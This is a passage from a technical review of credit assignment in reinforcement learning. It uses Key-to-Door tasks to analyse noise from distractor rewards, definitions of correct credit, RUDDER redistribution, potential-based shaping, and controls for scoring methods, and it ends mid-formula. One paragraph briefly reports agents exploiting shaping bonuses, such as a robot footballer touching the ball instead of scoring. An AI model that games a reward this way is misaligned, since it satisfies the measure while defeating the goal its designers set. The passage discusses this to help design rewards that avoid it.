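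In the standard version of the task, all their agents without value transport, a mechanism that sends credit directly to remembered steps, failed to pick up the key reliably. Hung and colleagues describe the apple variance in this version as "comparatively low", but that seems to be a mistake. With 120 places, a 30% chance of an apple in each and 5 points per apple, the variance is

$$120\cdot0.3\cdot0.7\cdot5^2=630,$$

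which is well above the highest level in their sweep. The failure is therefore what the sweep would lead one to expect.

They also compared the standard apple room with one where the apples were worth nothing and one that always had 36 apples worth 5 points each. The LSTM agent learned more slowly with the 36 valuable apples than with the worthless ones, even though an agent that collects all 36 gets the same total every time. This is probably because the agent first has to learn to collect them, and its total varies until then. The variable number of apples in the standard room hurt learning much more, because the total keeps varying even after the agent has become good at collecting.

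Active Visual Match gave a similar result. With worthless apples, a memory agent with a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the coloured square. With apples worth 1 point each, it learned slowly at a discount factor of 0.998. At a variance of 630, every agent without value transport failed to learn the search. This task was harder than Key-to-Door at the same variance, perhaps partly because guessing the colour earns 3.25 points on average. Knowing the colour therefore adds only 6.75 points, which lowers the squared effect from 100 to about 46.

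In Mesnard and colleagues' high-variance task, luck with the apples can change the return by 90 points, while the key changes it by only 1. The apples bring a total of either 10 or 100 points, so an agent that collects them all but never picks up the key has an average return of 55. Suppose that it now picks up the key once and opens the door for 1 point. In a lucky episode, its return is 46 points above that average, compared with 45 without the key. In an unlucky episode, its return is 44 points below the average, compared with 45 without the key.

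A standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together, solved the low-variance version of this task perfectly. In the high-variance version, it needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Because both versions have the same rooms and door reward, this difference is strong evidence that the apples caused the difficulty.

Learning to collect apples can also make the key's effect harder to learn, even as the agent's total return rises. Mesnard and colleagues found that the error in the agent's value predictions rose at the start of training because the agent was collecting more apples of unpredictable value. An agent that collects five apples earns either 5 or 50 points from them, which has a variance of about 506. If it collects all ten, it earns either 10 or 100 points, and the variance rises to 2,025.

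Noise is a problem even without delay. In another experiment by Mesnard and colleagues, each episode consists of a single choice. The agent sees a number, has to choose the same number, and immediately receives a reward that includes random noise. An ordinary policy-gradient agent performed much worse as they increased the noise.

An early action is also harder to learn when its effect on reward is small. In the task with interleaved query and answer rooms, the six subtasks gave 80, 4, 100, 6, 2 and 10 points for a correct choice. The actor-critic agent learned the subtasks worth 80 and 100 points, but had not reliably learned the others even after two billion steps. This fits the formula, in which the signal grows with the square of the effect. A subtask worth 100 points has a squared effect 100 times that of one worth 10.

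### When the agent rarely finds the key

If the agent never picks up the key, there is no pickup for any method to credit. In the one-choice formula, p is then zero, and so is the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the apples are worth. If p is small and there are no apples, the ratio is roughly p. With a key worth 10 points and a pickup rate of 1%, the ratio is about 0.010 without apples and 0.003 with an apple variance of 250. With the same apple variance and a pickup rate of 50%, it would be 0.1.

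In the chain task, a random agent reaches the trigger in about 2.1% of episodes, or about once in 47. Raposo and colleagues give a figure of 0.8%, or once in 128, which leaves out agents that step back once on the way. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, 8 begin with seven moves to the right, and another 14 include one move to the left before reaching the trigger on the ninth move, for a total of 22.

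Their comparison still holds after this correction. Their method solved the task reliably and the plain agent did not, although both should have had about the same chance of finding the trigger at the start. Exploration alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the plain agent failed.

Poor exploration can also result from poor credit assignment. In Latent Information Acquisition, where the agent has to touch three objects to find out which are good, Hung and colleagues found that a memory agent without value transport learned to walk into the same corner every time and touched only about one object per episode. Noisy updates may have led to this habit, which then kept the agent from getting the experience it needed. Someone who saw only the trained agent could mistake this for a failure to explore enough from the start.

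The number of pickups over all of training is more informative about credit assignment than the number at the end. If an agent picked up the key in 500 of its first 10,000 episodes but the rate never rose, it had examples to learn from and probably failed to assign credit. An agent that never picked up the key had no such examples, so the experiment did not test its credit assignment.

### Controls that separate the causes

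Researchers can find out which difficulty is responsible by changing one and holding the others fixed.

| Change | What it removes or reduces | What a failing agent's success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Make the apples worthless | The apple rewards and their variance | The apples were the obstacle |
| Keep the average apple total but reduce its variance | Variance only | Variance was the obstacle, not the size of the rewards |
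| Shorten the interval but keep the apple variance the same | Delay only | The delay was the obstacle |
| Supply recorded episodes that include pickups | The need to find the key | Exploration was the obstacle |

A researcher who lengthens an episode to test a longer delay can easily add noise by accident. In the umbrella problem, where only the first action affects the last reward, Zheng and colleagues show that the unrelated rewards have a total variance of (T − 1)σ² in an episode of T steps. Extending the episode from 10 steps to 100 therefore makes this variance 11 times as large. To test delay alone, the researcher has to reduce the variance of each reward by the same factor.

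The random number of apples causes a similar problem in Zheng and colleagues' version of Key-to-Door. It adds about 831 to the variance of the total reward when the mean reward per apple is 5 points, and would add about 3,325 if the mean were 10. Raising the mean therefore adds noise even if the variance of each apple's reward stays the same.

One useful control changes the learning rule but not the environment. It gives an agent handcrafted credit weights, so that actions in the key phase receive no credit for apples and the door reward is not discounted for the time spent in the apple room. This agent learned faster than all the others. Because the weights remove both the delay and the noise, the result doesn't show which of them mattered more. The weights also don't help an agent find its first key, so agents in this version evidently found it often enough to learn from.

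Recorded episodes give the most direct control over exploration, because a researcher can train every method on the same data, with the key picked up in exactly half the episodes. If a method still fails, the cause is not a lack of examples. However, this test only suits methods that can learn from another agent's behaviour. The plain policy-gradient update does not qualify, because it assumes that the agent's current policy produced the episodes.

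If some recordings come from a skilled agent and others from a beginner, the episodes with the key will probably also have more apples. A method that credited the key with the apple reward would then be reflecting a real correlation in the data. To prevent this, the researcher can use the simulator to pair each apple phase with two key phases, one with a pickup and one without.

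## What counts as correct credit, and how a method is scored against it

The simulator's log records the step at which the agent picked up the key, but not how much credit that step should receive. Several reasonable definitions assign credit to the pickup, but in different amounts. A researcher has to choose a definition before scoring a method, because credit that is exactly right under one definition can look badly wrong under another.

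### Four definitions applied to one episode

Suppose an agent picks up the key with probability 0.2. Once it has the key, it chooses to open the door with probability 0.9 and otherwise wanders until time runs out. Opening the door earns 10 points. The example has no discounting and leaves out the apples, which bring the same average reward with or without the key.

At the start, the expected late reward is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 points. It rises to 9 when the agent picks up the key (a gain of 7.2) and to 10 when the agent opens the door (a gain of 1). If the agent leaves the key behind, the expected reward falls to 0. In an episode where the agent takes the key and opens the door, four definitions give the following credit.

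| Definition | Picking up the key | Opening the door | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged event | 1 | 0 | The designer marked this action as decisive |
| 0/1 table | 1 | 1 | The door reward depends on this action |
| Advantage | 7.2 | 1 | Gain in expected return over the policy's average |
| Shapley share | 7.6 | 0.6 | Share of the 8.2 points by which this episode beat the average |

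The logged event is the easiest to use because it requires no estimation. It marks where credit should go but not how much, and it leaves out the door-opening action, even though the agent would earn nothing without it.

A 0/1 table has a row for each action and a column for each reward. In the umbrella problem, the row for the morning decision has a 1 under the last reward and a 0 under all the others. Zheng and colleagues show that counting only the last reward towards the morning decision still gives the ordinary advantage on average, but removes the noise from the rewards in between. The same is true for the key, where the weighted return after a pickup is 10 if the agent opens the door and 0 if it doesn't. That return averages 9, and subtracting the expected 1.8 leaves an advantage of 7.2.

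However, the pickup and the opening both have a 1 under the door reward, so multiplying the weights by the reward gives each the full 10 points, or 20 in total, instead of dividing the 10 between them. A strict table would also have a 1 for every step that could have changed whether the agent reached the key, which may be most steps in the key phase.

The advantage does give an amount, but it requires deciding what the agent controls. In this example, the agent chooses whether to open the door. If the door instead jammed at random one time in ten, the predicted return would still rise by 1 when it opened, so the predicted return alone can't distinguish the two cases. But that rise would be due to luck, and the agent's action at the door would have an advantage of zero.

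The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among several players by giving each one its average contribution across all the orders in which they could join. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat each action in an episode as a player. They replay the episode with some actions replaced by draws from a baseline policy, reusing the original random events wherever the replay still matches the episode. The drop in return measures what the replaced actions contributed.

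Take the agent's own policy as the baseline. If the researcher replaces only the pickup, the agent takes the key again with probability 0.2, so the average return drops from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Replacing only the opening loses 1, and replacing both loses 8.2. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{key}}=\tfrac12(8)+\tfrac12(8.2-1)=7.6,\qquad \phi_{\text{door}}=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(8.2-8)=0.6.$$

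The pickup's share is larger than its advantage because the agent opened the door in this episode. If the agent takes the key and then fails to open the door, the same calculation gives 3.6 to the pickup and −5.4 to the failure. The agent opens the door in nine out of ten episodes in which it takes the key, so the pickup's average share is 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 7.2, which equals its advantage.

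Li and colleagues prefer to assign credit within each episode because an advantage averages over everything the policy might do next. In their "Skill vs. Luck" task, the first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets 1 point or nothing, and on the luck branch a coin toss decides. An agent that acts at random expects half a point on either branch, so its first action has an advantage of zero. But if it takes the skill branch and gets the last action right, the first action's Shapley share is 0.125. On the luck branch the share is zero on average, which supports their view that the first action deserves more credit on the skill branch. The ranking can reverse in individual episodes, because the same formula gives the first action 0.25 when the agent wins the coin toss.

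### Correct credit depends on the policy

Now suppose that training has raised the probability of picking up the key to 0.95. The expected late reward at the start is then 8.55, so the pickup raises it by only 0.45. The key and the door haven't changed, but the agent now almost always takes the key, so taking it is only slightly better than the agent's average behavior.

If the agent picks up the key with probability p, the advantage of taking it is 9(1 − p) and the advantage of leaving it is −9p. As the policy improves and p rises from 0.2 to 0.95, the credit for taking the key shrinks and the blame for leaving it grows from 1.8 to 8.55. The difference between the two advantages is always 9, so researchers can use it as a reference that stays fixed during training, provided that the test includes episodes in which the agent does not take the key.

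The largest credit can also move from the key to the door. The rise at the door is always 1, so when p exceeds 8/9, the door receives more credit than the key in a successful episode. A researcher who checks only whether credit peaks at the pickup would then mark exact credit as wrong.

Credit can also move to earlier steps. The example treats the pickup as a single choice, but in a real episode the agent first has to walk to the key. If a few steps toward the key raise the chance of a pickup from 20% to 60%, the expected late reward rises from 1.8 to 5.4 before the agent touches the key. Those steps then get 3.6 points of credit, and the pickup gets the remaining 3.6.

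The baseline in a Shapley calculation has a similar influence. Li and colleagues illustrate this with DoorKey, a small grid task in which the agent collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They analysed one optimal 13-step route under two baselines. When the baseline was an agent that acts uniformly at random, the steps up to the door received almost equal credit, since each had to be right for the agent to succeed. Credit tapered off after the door, where a random agent has a fair chance of reaching the goal.

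The other baseline was an agent that walks straight towards the goal and ignores the walls. This agent already acts correctly once the door is open, so the steps after the door received almost no credit. The pickup, the unlocking and the steps in the first room that this agent would get wrong shared the credit equally. Under both baselines, the pickup received about as much credit as the unlocking but did not stand out from everything else. DoorKey has no apples and only five steps between the key and the door, so it illustrates the definition but doesn't test how well a method copes with distraction.

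Li and colleagues also list properties that credit should have.

| Property | What it requires in the key example |
|---|---|
| Admissibility | An action that cannot affect the door reward gets zero |
| Power | An action that does affect it gets something other than zero |
| Normality | Of two actions with the same effect, the one that the policy would probably have taken anyway gets less |
| Effect scaling | The pickup gets more if the door pays more |
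| Efficiency | The credits add up to the episode's return minus the baseline's return |

Normality requires the fading from 7.2 to 0.45, so the fading is not a defect. In their comparison of about a dozen methods, only their own satisfies all five properties, while RUDDER, a reward-redistribution method, fully satisfies only efficiency. The comparison uses ticks and crosses, not measured errors, and the properties come from the framework on which they built their method, so the standard somewhat favors it.

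Their claim about power also needs a qualification, because the pickup's share can be zero even though the agent couldn't open the door without the key. This happens when the policy always takes the key and serves as its own baseline, since every replacement is then another pickup. Power therefore requires a baseline that sometimes leaves the key behind, and even then positive and negative contributions could cancel out.

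The shares worked well as a training signal in small tasks. The closest one to the umbrella problem has 100 steps, and only the first action affects the final reward, which averages 1 after the right choice and 0 after the wrong one. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley agent succeeded in all runs, compared with about 58% for plain policy gradients and 5% for PPO, a widely used refinement of them. Li and colleagues count the steps their agent spends on replays, but only their agent can replay an episode with the same noise, so the noise cancels out when the agent compares the two versions. Such replays need a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In the Skill vs. Luck task without noise, several older methods did as well or better.

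### Recovering a reward and redistributing it

A learned reward can be correct in two incompatible ways. It can reproduce the environment's reward exactly, giving 10 points when the agent opens the door and nothing when it picks up the key, or it can redistribute that reward so that most of it comes at the key pickup. If the learned reward stays flat at the pickup, the model may have recovered the reward perfectly or failed completely, depending on whether it was meant to reproduce the reward or redistribute it.

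Exact recovery of the reward is useful when someone has to infer it from examples or preferences, but it leaves the delay unchanged. An agent trained on the recovered reward has the same credit-assignment problem as one trained on the original.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, give a precise condition for a good redistribution in tasks where the whole reward comes at the end. At every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come should be zero, so that the agent can learn from the immediate reward alone. They prove that this is equivalent to paying, at each step, the change in expected return from one state and action to the next:

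$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where q^π(s, a) is the expected return in the original task after action a in state s. In the key example, this gives the following payments.

| Episode | At the start | At the key | At the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 1.8 | 7.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Takes the key, fails to open the door | 1.8 | 7.2 | −9 | 0 |
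| Leaves the key | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |

After a pickup, the reward still to come is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero as required. The redistributed rewards also add up to the original reward in every episode. The 1.8 points at the start do not depend on the agent's actions, so they do not affect which actions it learns to prefer.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) applies this condition to language models that write out a long chain of reasoning and receive a reward only for the final answer. The paper also distinguishes credit from attribution, which concerns what led to the trajectory rather than to the reward. In Key-to-Door, a turn in the apple room helps explain where the agent walked next, but it does not help open the door.

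The difference between recovery and redistribution is clearest in Raposo and colleagues' variant, where the key only shortens a penalty period. An exact copy of the environment's reward includes no reward for the key or the door, but the credit their model learned spiked when the agent picked up the key.

Delayed Catch has two right answers, even though the ordinary game provides an obvious reference. One is to recover the ordinary game's reward, which gives 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. The other is to redistribute the final score. For an agent that catches half the balls, this assigns +0.5 to a catch and −0.5 to a miss, because each changes the expected final score by half a point. Raposo and colleagues found spikes at catches and small dips at misses, which is closer to the redistribution.

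### When a changed reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The same policies are therefore best in both tasks. Redistributing rewards produces a return-equivalent task because it preserves each episode's total reward.

The guarantee that redistribution preserves the best policy applies to undiscounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten points that arrive 450 steps after the pickup are worth only 0.11 at the pickup, so an agent would not give up one point to get the key. If the environment gave 7.2 of those points at the pickup, the agent would give up several. Redistribution would then change the best policy, although probably in the direction the designer wanted.

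A redistribution can be return-equivalent and still put credit in the wrong place. For example, a program that waits for the episode to end and then moves the door's 10 points to a randomly chosen apple preserves every total. The best policy stays the same, but the agent gets no help in learning what to do about the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept this, saying that a poor redistribution still permits correct learning and a good one makes it much faster.

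An added bonus works differently, because it changes the totals. Suppose the researcher keeps the door's 10 points and adds 5 for picking up the key. In the standard task this is harmless, since the best policy takes the key anyway. But if fetching the key meant missing apples worth 12 points, the best policy without the bonus would be to leave the key, which is worth only 9 points to this agent. The bonus would raise the key's value to 14, so the best policy would be to fetch it. If the agent could also drop the key and pick it up again, three pickups would earn 15 points, more than opening the door.

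Agents learn to exploit such bonuses. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two well-known examples. A robot footballer given a bonus for getting the ball may earn more from touching it than from scoring, and an agent given a bonus for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles and never reach its destination.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

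$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode add up to the final potential minus the starting one, because everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all episodes from the same start change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. An agent that repeatedly drops the key loses on each drop what it gained on the pickup.

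They also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. The flat 5-point bonus is one of these other changes. It was harmless in the standard task only because the agent loses no reward by fetching the key and can't drop it.

Potential-based shaping and redistribution can give the same rewards. Let the potential be the policy's own predicted return: 1.8 at the start, 9 with the key, and 0 after leaving the key behind or once the episode ends. Picking up the key then gives 7.2, leaving it behind gives −1.8, and opening the door gives 10 − 9 = 1. These are the rewards in the table above without the 1.8 at the start. The potential in this example cancels nine of the door's ten points, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping cannot produce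 an optimal redistribution because it keeps the original reward. Their argument is right for most potentials. Using this potential is difficult in practice because the designer would need to know the predicted return in advance and update it as the policy improves.

A reward change that preserves the best policy does not guarantee that the agent learns that policy faster. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the environment's rewards. Shifting the potential by a constant can make shaping more effective, even though the ordering of states by potential stays the same.

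This freedom makes learned rewards ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. If a researcher judges learned reward functions only by the best policies they lead to, those that differ only by these changes look equally good, even though some give reward at the key and others only at the door. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at the reward values directly.

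### The scores and what chance would give

The simplest score, the average reward in the last room, measures only behaviour. For the example agent, it is 1.8 points when p is 0.2 and 8.55 when p is 0.95. It can't exceed 9 unless the agent also gets better at opening the door.

The top-step hit rate is the fraction of successful episodes in which the step with the most credit is the pickup. An episode in the version by Zheng and colleagues has 120 steps, so a random choice is right 0.8% of the time. But the key phase has only 15 steps, so a method that has learned only that the first room matters can pick a random step there and be right 6.7% of the time, which makes 6.7% the relevant chance level. Over 100 episodes, such a method's hit rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 9% would be very weak evidence that a method can tell the pickup from other steps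 in the room.

A less strict score is the share of credit that falls within a short window around the pickup. It is useful for methods that place credit a step or two late, as methods that score observations often do, because the agent first sees the effect of its action on the next step. The share is best computed from absolute values, since positive and negative credit can otherwise cancel and the share may exceed 100%.

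The next table shows both scores for the exact redistribution in successful episodes. The scores exclude the constant reward at the start and count the pickup as a single choice. The window is five steps long.

| Score | Random credit | Exact credit, p = 0.2 | Exact credit, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top step of the whole episode is the pickup | 0.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Top step of the key phase is the pickup | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
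| Share of all credit in the window | 4.2% | 88% | 31% |
| Share of key-phase credit in the window | 33% | 100% | 100% |

For a well-trained agent, exact credit scores 0% on the whole-episode hit rate because the door now gets more credit than the key. Scoring only the key phase fixes this, but no longer penalises a method for crediting apples. It is better to report both scores and compare them with those of exact credit on the same episodes, rather than with 100%. It also helps to test every method on the same recorded episodes, from a policy that takes the key about half the time.

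When several actions matter, a researcher can score a method by its precision, the fraction of marked steps that are decisive, and its recall, the fraction of decisive steps that are marked. Suppose a 120-step episode has three decisive actions and the method marks four steps, two of them correctly. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. Marking four steps at random would give 2.5% and 3.3% on average. The researcher should set the threshold for marking a step on separate episodes, because tuning it on the test episodes can make almost any method look better. These scores also depend on the definition of credit. If credit is defined by comparison with a random agent, nearly every step on the DoorKey route is decisive, so precision is close to 100% whichever steps the method marks.

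If the reference is a full table, the researcher can measure the average error over its entries. Most of these entries are zero, so a low average error can be misleading. In an umbrella episode with 100 rewards, the row for the first action contains a single 1, so a method that outputs only zeros gets 99% of that row right. The researcher should therefore report the errors on the ones and the zeros separately.

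The error also depends heavily on whether the reference is a recovered or a redistributed reward. When the reference is the redistribution for p = 0.2, an exact copy of the environment's reward is 7.2 points too low at the key and 9 points too high at the door, for a total squared error of about 133. A model that always outputs zero is off by 7.2 at the key and 1 at the door, for a total of about 53, so it scores better than a model that has recovered the reward perfectly.

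The gradient signal-to-noise ratio, introduced above to show how the apples hide the key's effect, can also measure how much a method's credit helps the agent learn. The calculation is short for the example agent with p = 0.2, which makes one choice in the key phase. Suppose it also collects apples whose rewards have a total variance of 1,094, as in the standard setting of Zheng and colleagues.

| Credit given to the choice about the key | Signal-to-noise ratio |
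|---|---|
| Full return, minus its average | 0.011 |
| Door reward only, minus its average | 0.36 |
| Exact advantage | 0.44 |

Most of the improvement comes from ignoring the apples. Knowing the exact advantage adds only a little, because it only removes the variation in whether the agent opens the door.

An update can be consistently wrong and still have a high ratio. For example, a method that always rewards the agent for walking to an empty corner has little noise but teaches the wrong thing. The researcher should therefore also check that the average update points in the same direction as the true gradient. The ratio also falls as the policy improves. At p = 0.95, even the exact advantage gives only about 0.06.

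### Controls that a score needs

A method can score well above chance without having connected the key to the door. Four controls catch the most likely shortcuts.

A position-only rule always puts the credit on the same timestep, whatever happened in the episode. If an agent picks up the key at step 6 in 30% of the test episodes, the rule "always choose step 6" has a hit rate of 30%. That is far above the 6.7% expected if pickups were equally likely at every step of the key phase. The researcher can find the best such rule by counting pickup times in the log. A method has to beat that rule to show that it responds to what happened in the episode.

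A detector of visible changes gives credit whenever something on the screen appears or disappears. The key may be the only thing that disappears in the first room, so the detector could find every pickup there without using the door reward. If the detector matches a learned method's score, that score isn't evidence that the method has learned what the key is for.

A decoy key separates these two explanations. It looks much like the real key and also disappears when the agent touches it, but it does not open the door. A method that has found the cause should credit the real key and give the decoy no credit. The agent must be able to take both keys in the same episode. If it can take only one, taking the decoy means losing the door reward, so the decoy deserves negative credit. The researcher also has to vary which keys the agent takes, because if the agent always takes both, it is impossible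 to tell from the data which one opens the door.

In the last control, the researcher randomly shuffles the credit amounts that a method produced in an episode across its steps, then trains a new agent on the result. This changes where the credit falls but not the amounts. If the new agent learns equally well, the location of the credit did not cause the improvement. Researchers have also tried this on language-model agents that use tools. In Key-to-Door, shuffling over all 120 steps is a weak test because it moves the largest amount out of the first room seven times in eight. Shuffling only within the key phase tests whether the method credits picking up the key rather than just being in the room.

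### What papers report

Many of the papers that introduced these methods rely on returns and pictures. For Key-to-Door, Raposo and colleagues plot the learned credit over three example episodes, each with a clear spike at the pickup. They describe the spike as consistent but give no hit rate. For their chain task, they come closer to a proper score by averaging the credit at each position over many episodes and showing its standard deviation.

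They also acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, their method doesn't determine which one gets the credit. This matters most in versions with a "has key" flag, where every step after the pickup predicts the door equally well. Three clean episodes can't show how often the credit goes to a step other than the pickup.

Zheng and colleagues chose some of their tasks partly because the tasks are small enough to display every learned weight, and they interpret the weights by comparing them with the task's structure. Li and colleagues compare the credit from several methods on the skill and luck branches and plot their own method's credit along the single DoorKey route. They count a training run as successful only if the agent chooses the best action with a probability above 0.9 in every state where the choice matters, for 200 episodes in a row. This criterion is stricter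 than requiring a high return and uses the task's known structure, but it measures the agent's behavior rather than how it assigns credit.

Pictures provide some evidence. A method that picked a random step in a 15-step key phase would have a 1 in 3,375 chance of finding the pickup in all of three episodes. But this calculation assumes that nobody selected the episodes for their clarity, and even then, three hits out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true hit rate as low as 37%. With 30 hits in 30 randomly chosen episodes, the lower limit would be about 90%.

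## Learned rewards tested on whether they rise at the decisive action

Researchers usually have no examples of correct credit on which to train a reward model, so they train it to predict something they can observe, such as an episode's return, and derive a reward for each step from its predictions. This does not guarantee that the reward will rise when the agent picks up the key. Whether it does depends on what the model has to predict and which observations make the prediction easy.

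### Paying the change in predicted return

RUDDER, the reward-redistribution method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, runs an LSTM over a completed episode. At each step the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode, and the learned reward is the change in that prediction.

With a squared-error loss, the best prediction at any point is the average return of the episodes that began the same way. A perfectly trained network therefore produces the exact redistribution described above, with a jump at the pickup. If the network were trained only on its final prediction, its predictions would not have to change until the door opened, and the earlier ones would mean little.

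In practice, the predictions are only roughly right. Suppose a network makes these predictions in an episode where the apples give no points and the door gives 10.

| Moment | Predicted return | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Picks up the key | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Enters the apple room | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Opens the door | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| After the episode | 10 (actual) | 0.3 |

The last row is a correction that Arjona-Medina and colleagues add so that the rewards sum exactly to the return. The total is therefore correct even though the 0.6 points for entering the apple room are a mistake.

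Valuable apples make it harder to check whether a learned reward rises when the agent picks up the key. RUDDER redistributes the whole return, so its reward should also respond to apples. In Mesnard and colleagues' high-variance task, an agent that collects all ten apples learns from the first one whether they will bring 10 points or 100. The correct prediction of the return then jumps up or down by 45 points, while the key is worth only 1. Even a perfect RUDDER reward would therefore peak at an apple, so a fair test has to train the network on the door reward alone or score only the key phase.

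A "has key" flag causes a different problem. If the last observation shows the flag, the network can predict the return from that observation without using the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To avoid it, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states, so that the flag appears only at the step where it changes. The network then has to store the event to use it later. For Atari video games, they also supplied the current frame, so the input would again include a permanently displayed key icon.

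Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly to avoid spurious rewards. A network without memory predicts the return afresh at every step, and each small error becomes a reward. If its predictions erroneously changed by 0.1 points at each of 90 steps in the apple room, the absolute credit would add up to 9 points, more than the 7.2 due to the pickup in the earlier example. An LSTM tends to keep its internal state until something important happens, so its errors at neighbouring steps are similar and mostly cancel. The paper still lists spurious rewards among the method's limitations, along with very long sequences.

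In Trace-Back, a controlled task with known decisive actions, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. For an agent that chooses among the four directions at random, the exact reward redistribution gives about 9.4 points to the correct first move and 37.5 to the correct second move.

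The RUDDER paper could have compared the learned rewards with such values, but it instead reported how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the standard methods and potential-based shaping, and its lead grew with the delay. The learned rewards evidently helped, but the learning times don't show how much of the reward fell on the first two moves. The direct evidence of where the reward falls is a plot of one episode of the Atari game Bowling, in which it falls on moves that steer the ball towards the pins.

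Later methods decompose the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One fits per-step rewards so that their sum matches the return, another divides the return equally among all steps, and a third compromises between the two by fitting the return using a random subset of steps.

Dividing each episode's reward equally among its steps can still help identify the key pickup when the shares are averaged over many episodes. The agent in the earlier example picks up the key in 20% of episodes and then opens the door 90% of the time. With 120 steps per episode, the average reward per step is 9/120 = 0.075 points in episodes where it picks up the key and 1.8/120 = 0.015 points over all episodes. A model trained on these equal shares would learn a higher reward for the pickup than for a step that occurs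 in every episode. It would also learn a high reward for anything else that tends to happen in successful episodes.

### A comparison on a watch-repair task

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explained RUDDER with the example of a watchmaker deciding whether a repair will pay for itself. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a small watch-repair task to compare RUDDER with a method that searches for the cause directly.

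In this task, the agent sees one of four watch brands and decides whether to repair the watch. Nothing it does in the next 50 steps matters. Two counters record random delivery problems, and at the end a repaired watch earns its sale price minus the delivery costs. A repair gains 3.5 points on average for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. The delivery problems give the return of a repaired watch a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a single episode provides very little evidence of whether the repair was worthwhile.

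Selvakumar's method tracks five parts of the state: whether the watch is repaired, the two counters, the brand and the time. For each part, it compares how often the value changes after each of the two actions, using the statistic

$$z=\frac{|\rho_0-\rho_1|}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)}},$$

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the rates of change after each action, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of times the agent took each action, and p̂ is the overall rate of change. If z is above 4, the method treats that part of the state as controlled by the agent. It then marks the steps where a controlled part can change and estimates the return of each action there.

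The method first applies the test after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. By then, an agent acting at random will have chosen "repair" about 1,000 times, but only the choice at the start of an episode changes the watch. The watch therefore changes after about 20 of the 1,000 repair actions and none of the 1,000 others, which gives a z of about 4.5. In all 20 training runs, the method correctly identified the repaired flag as the only part the agent controlled.

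The bookmarking method needed 1,532 episodes on average to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. Nineteen of its 20 runs needed fewer episodes than every RUDDER run. The other took 7,757 episodes, more than all but one of the RUDDER runs.

The speed of those 19 runs probably depends more on the settings than on how quickly the method finds the cause. The method has to try each action at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes after the 40 or so before the first test. About half of these forced choices are wrong, and a run succeeds only when at most 37 of the last 750 decisions were wrong. A run is therefore unlikely to succeed much before episode 1,195, and the 19 runs finished between episodes 1,196 and 1,221.

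The task also suits the method unusually well, because its state has five separate parts, one of which records the decisive action. In Key-to-Door, the agent's moves change its position at almost every step, so the same test would mark nearly every step. Because the test doesn't use the reward, it would also mark a decoy key as readily as the real one, and only the estimated returns could then distinguish them. Selvakumar measured how fast RUDDER learned but not which steps it rewarded, so the comparison doesn't show whether RUDDER was slower because it credited the wrong steps.

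### Predicting each reward from earlier states

Raposo and colleagues avoid mixing apples with the key by explaining one reward at a time. Their method, Synthetic Returns, stores a representation of every state in the episode so far. It trains three networks, b, c and g, to predict the current reward r_t. The prediction is

$$\hat r_t=b(s_t)+g(s_t)\,\big[c(s_0)+c(s_1)+\dots+c(s_{t-1})\big],$$

and training minimises its squared distance from the actual reward.

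The term b(s_t) is the part of the reward that the model predicts from the current state alone. Each c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate g(s_t), between 0 and 1, scales these contributions. When the agent touches an apple, the current state is enough to predict the reward, so the gate can stay near zero. At the door, the current state looks the same with or without the key, so the model can predict the 5 points only by opening the gate and giving the key pickup a contribution of 5.

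The contribution c(s_t) doesn't depend on the later state, so the method can calculate it as soon as the agent picks up the key. The agent is then trained on

$$\tilde r_t=\alpha\,c(s_t)+\beta\,r_t,$$

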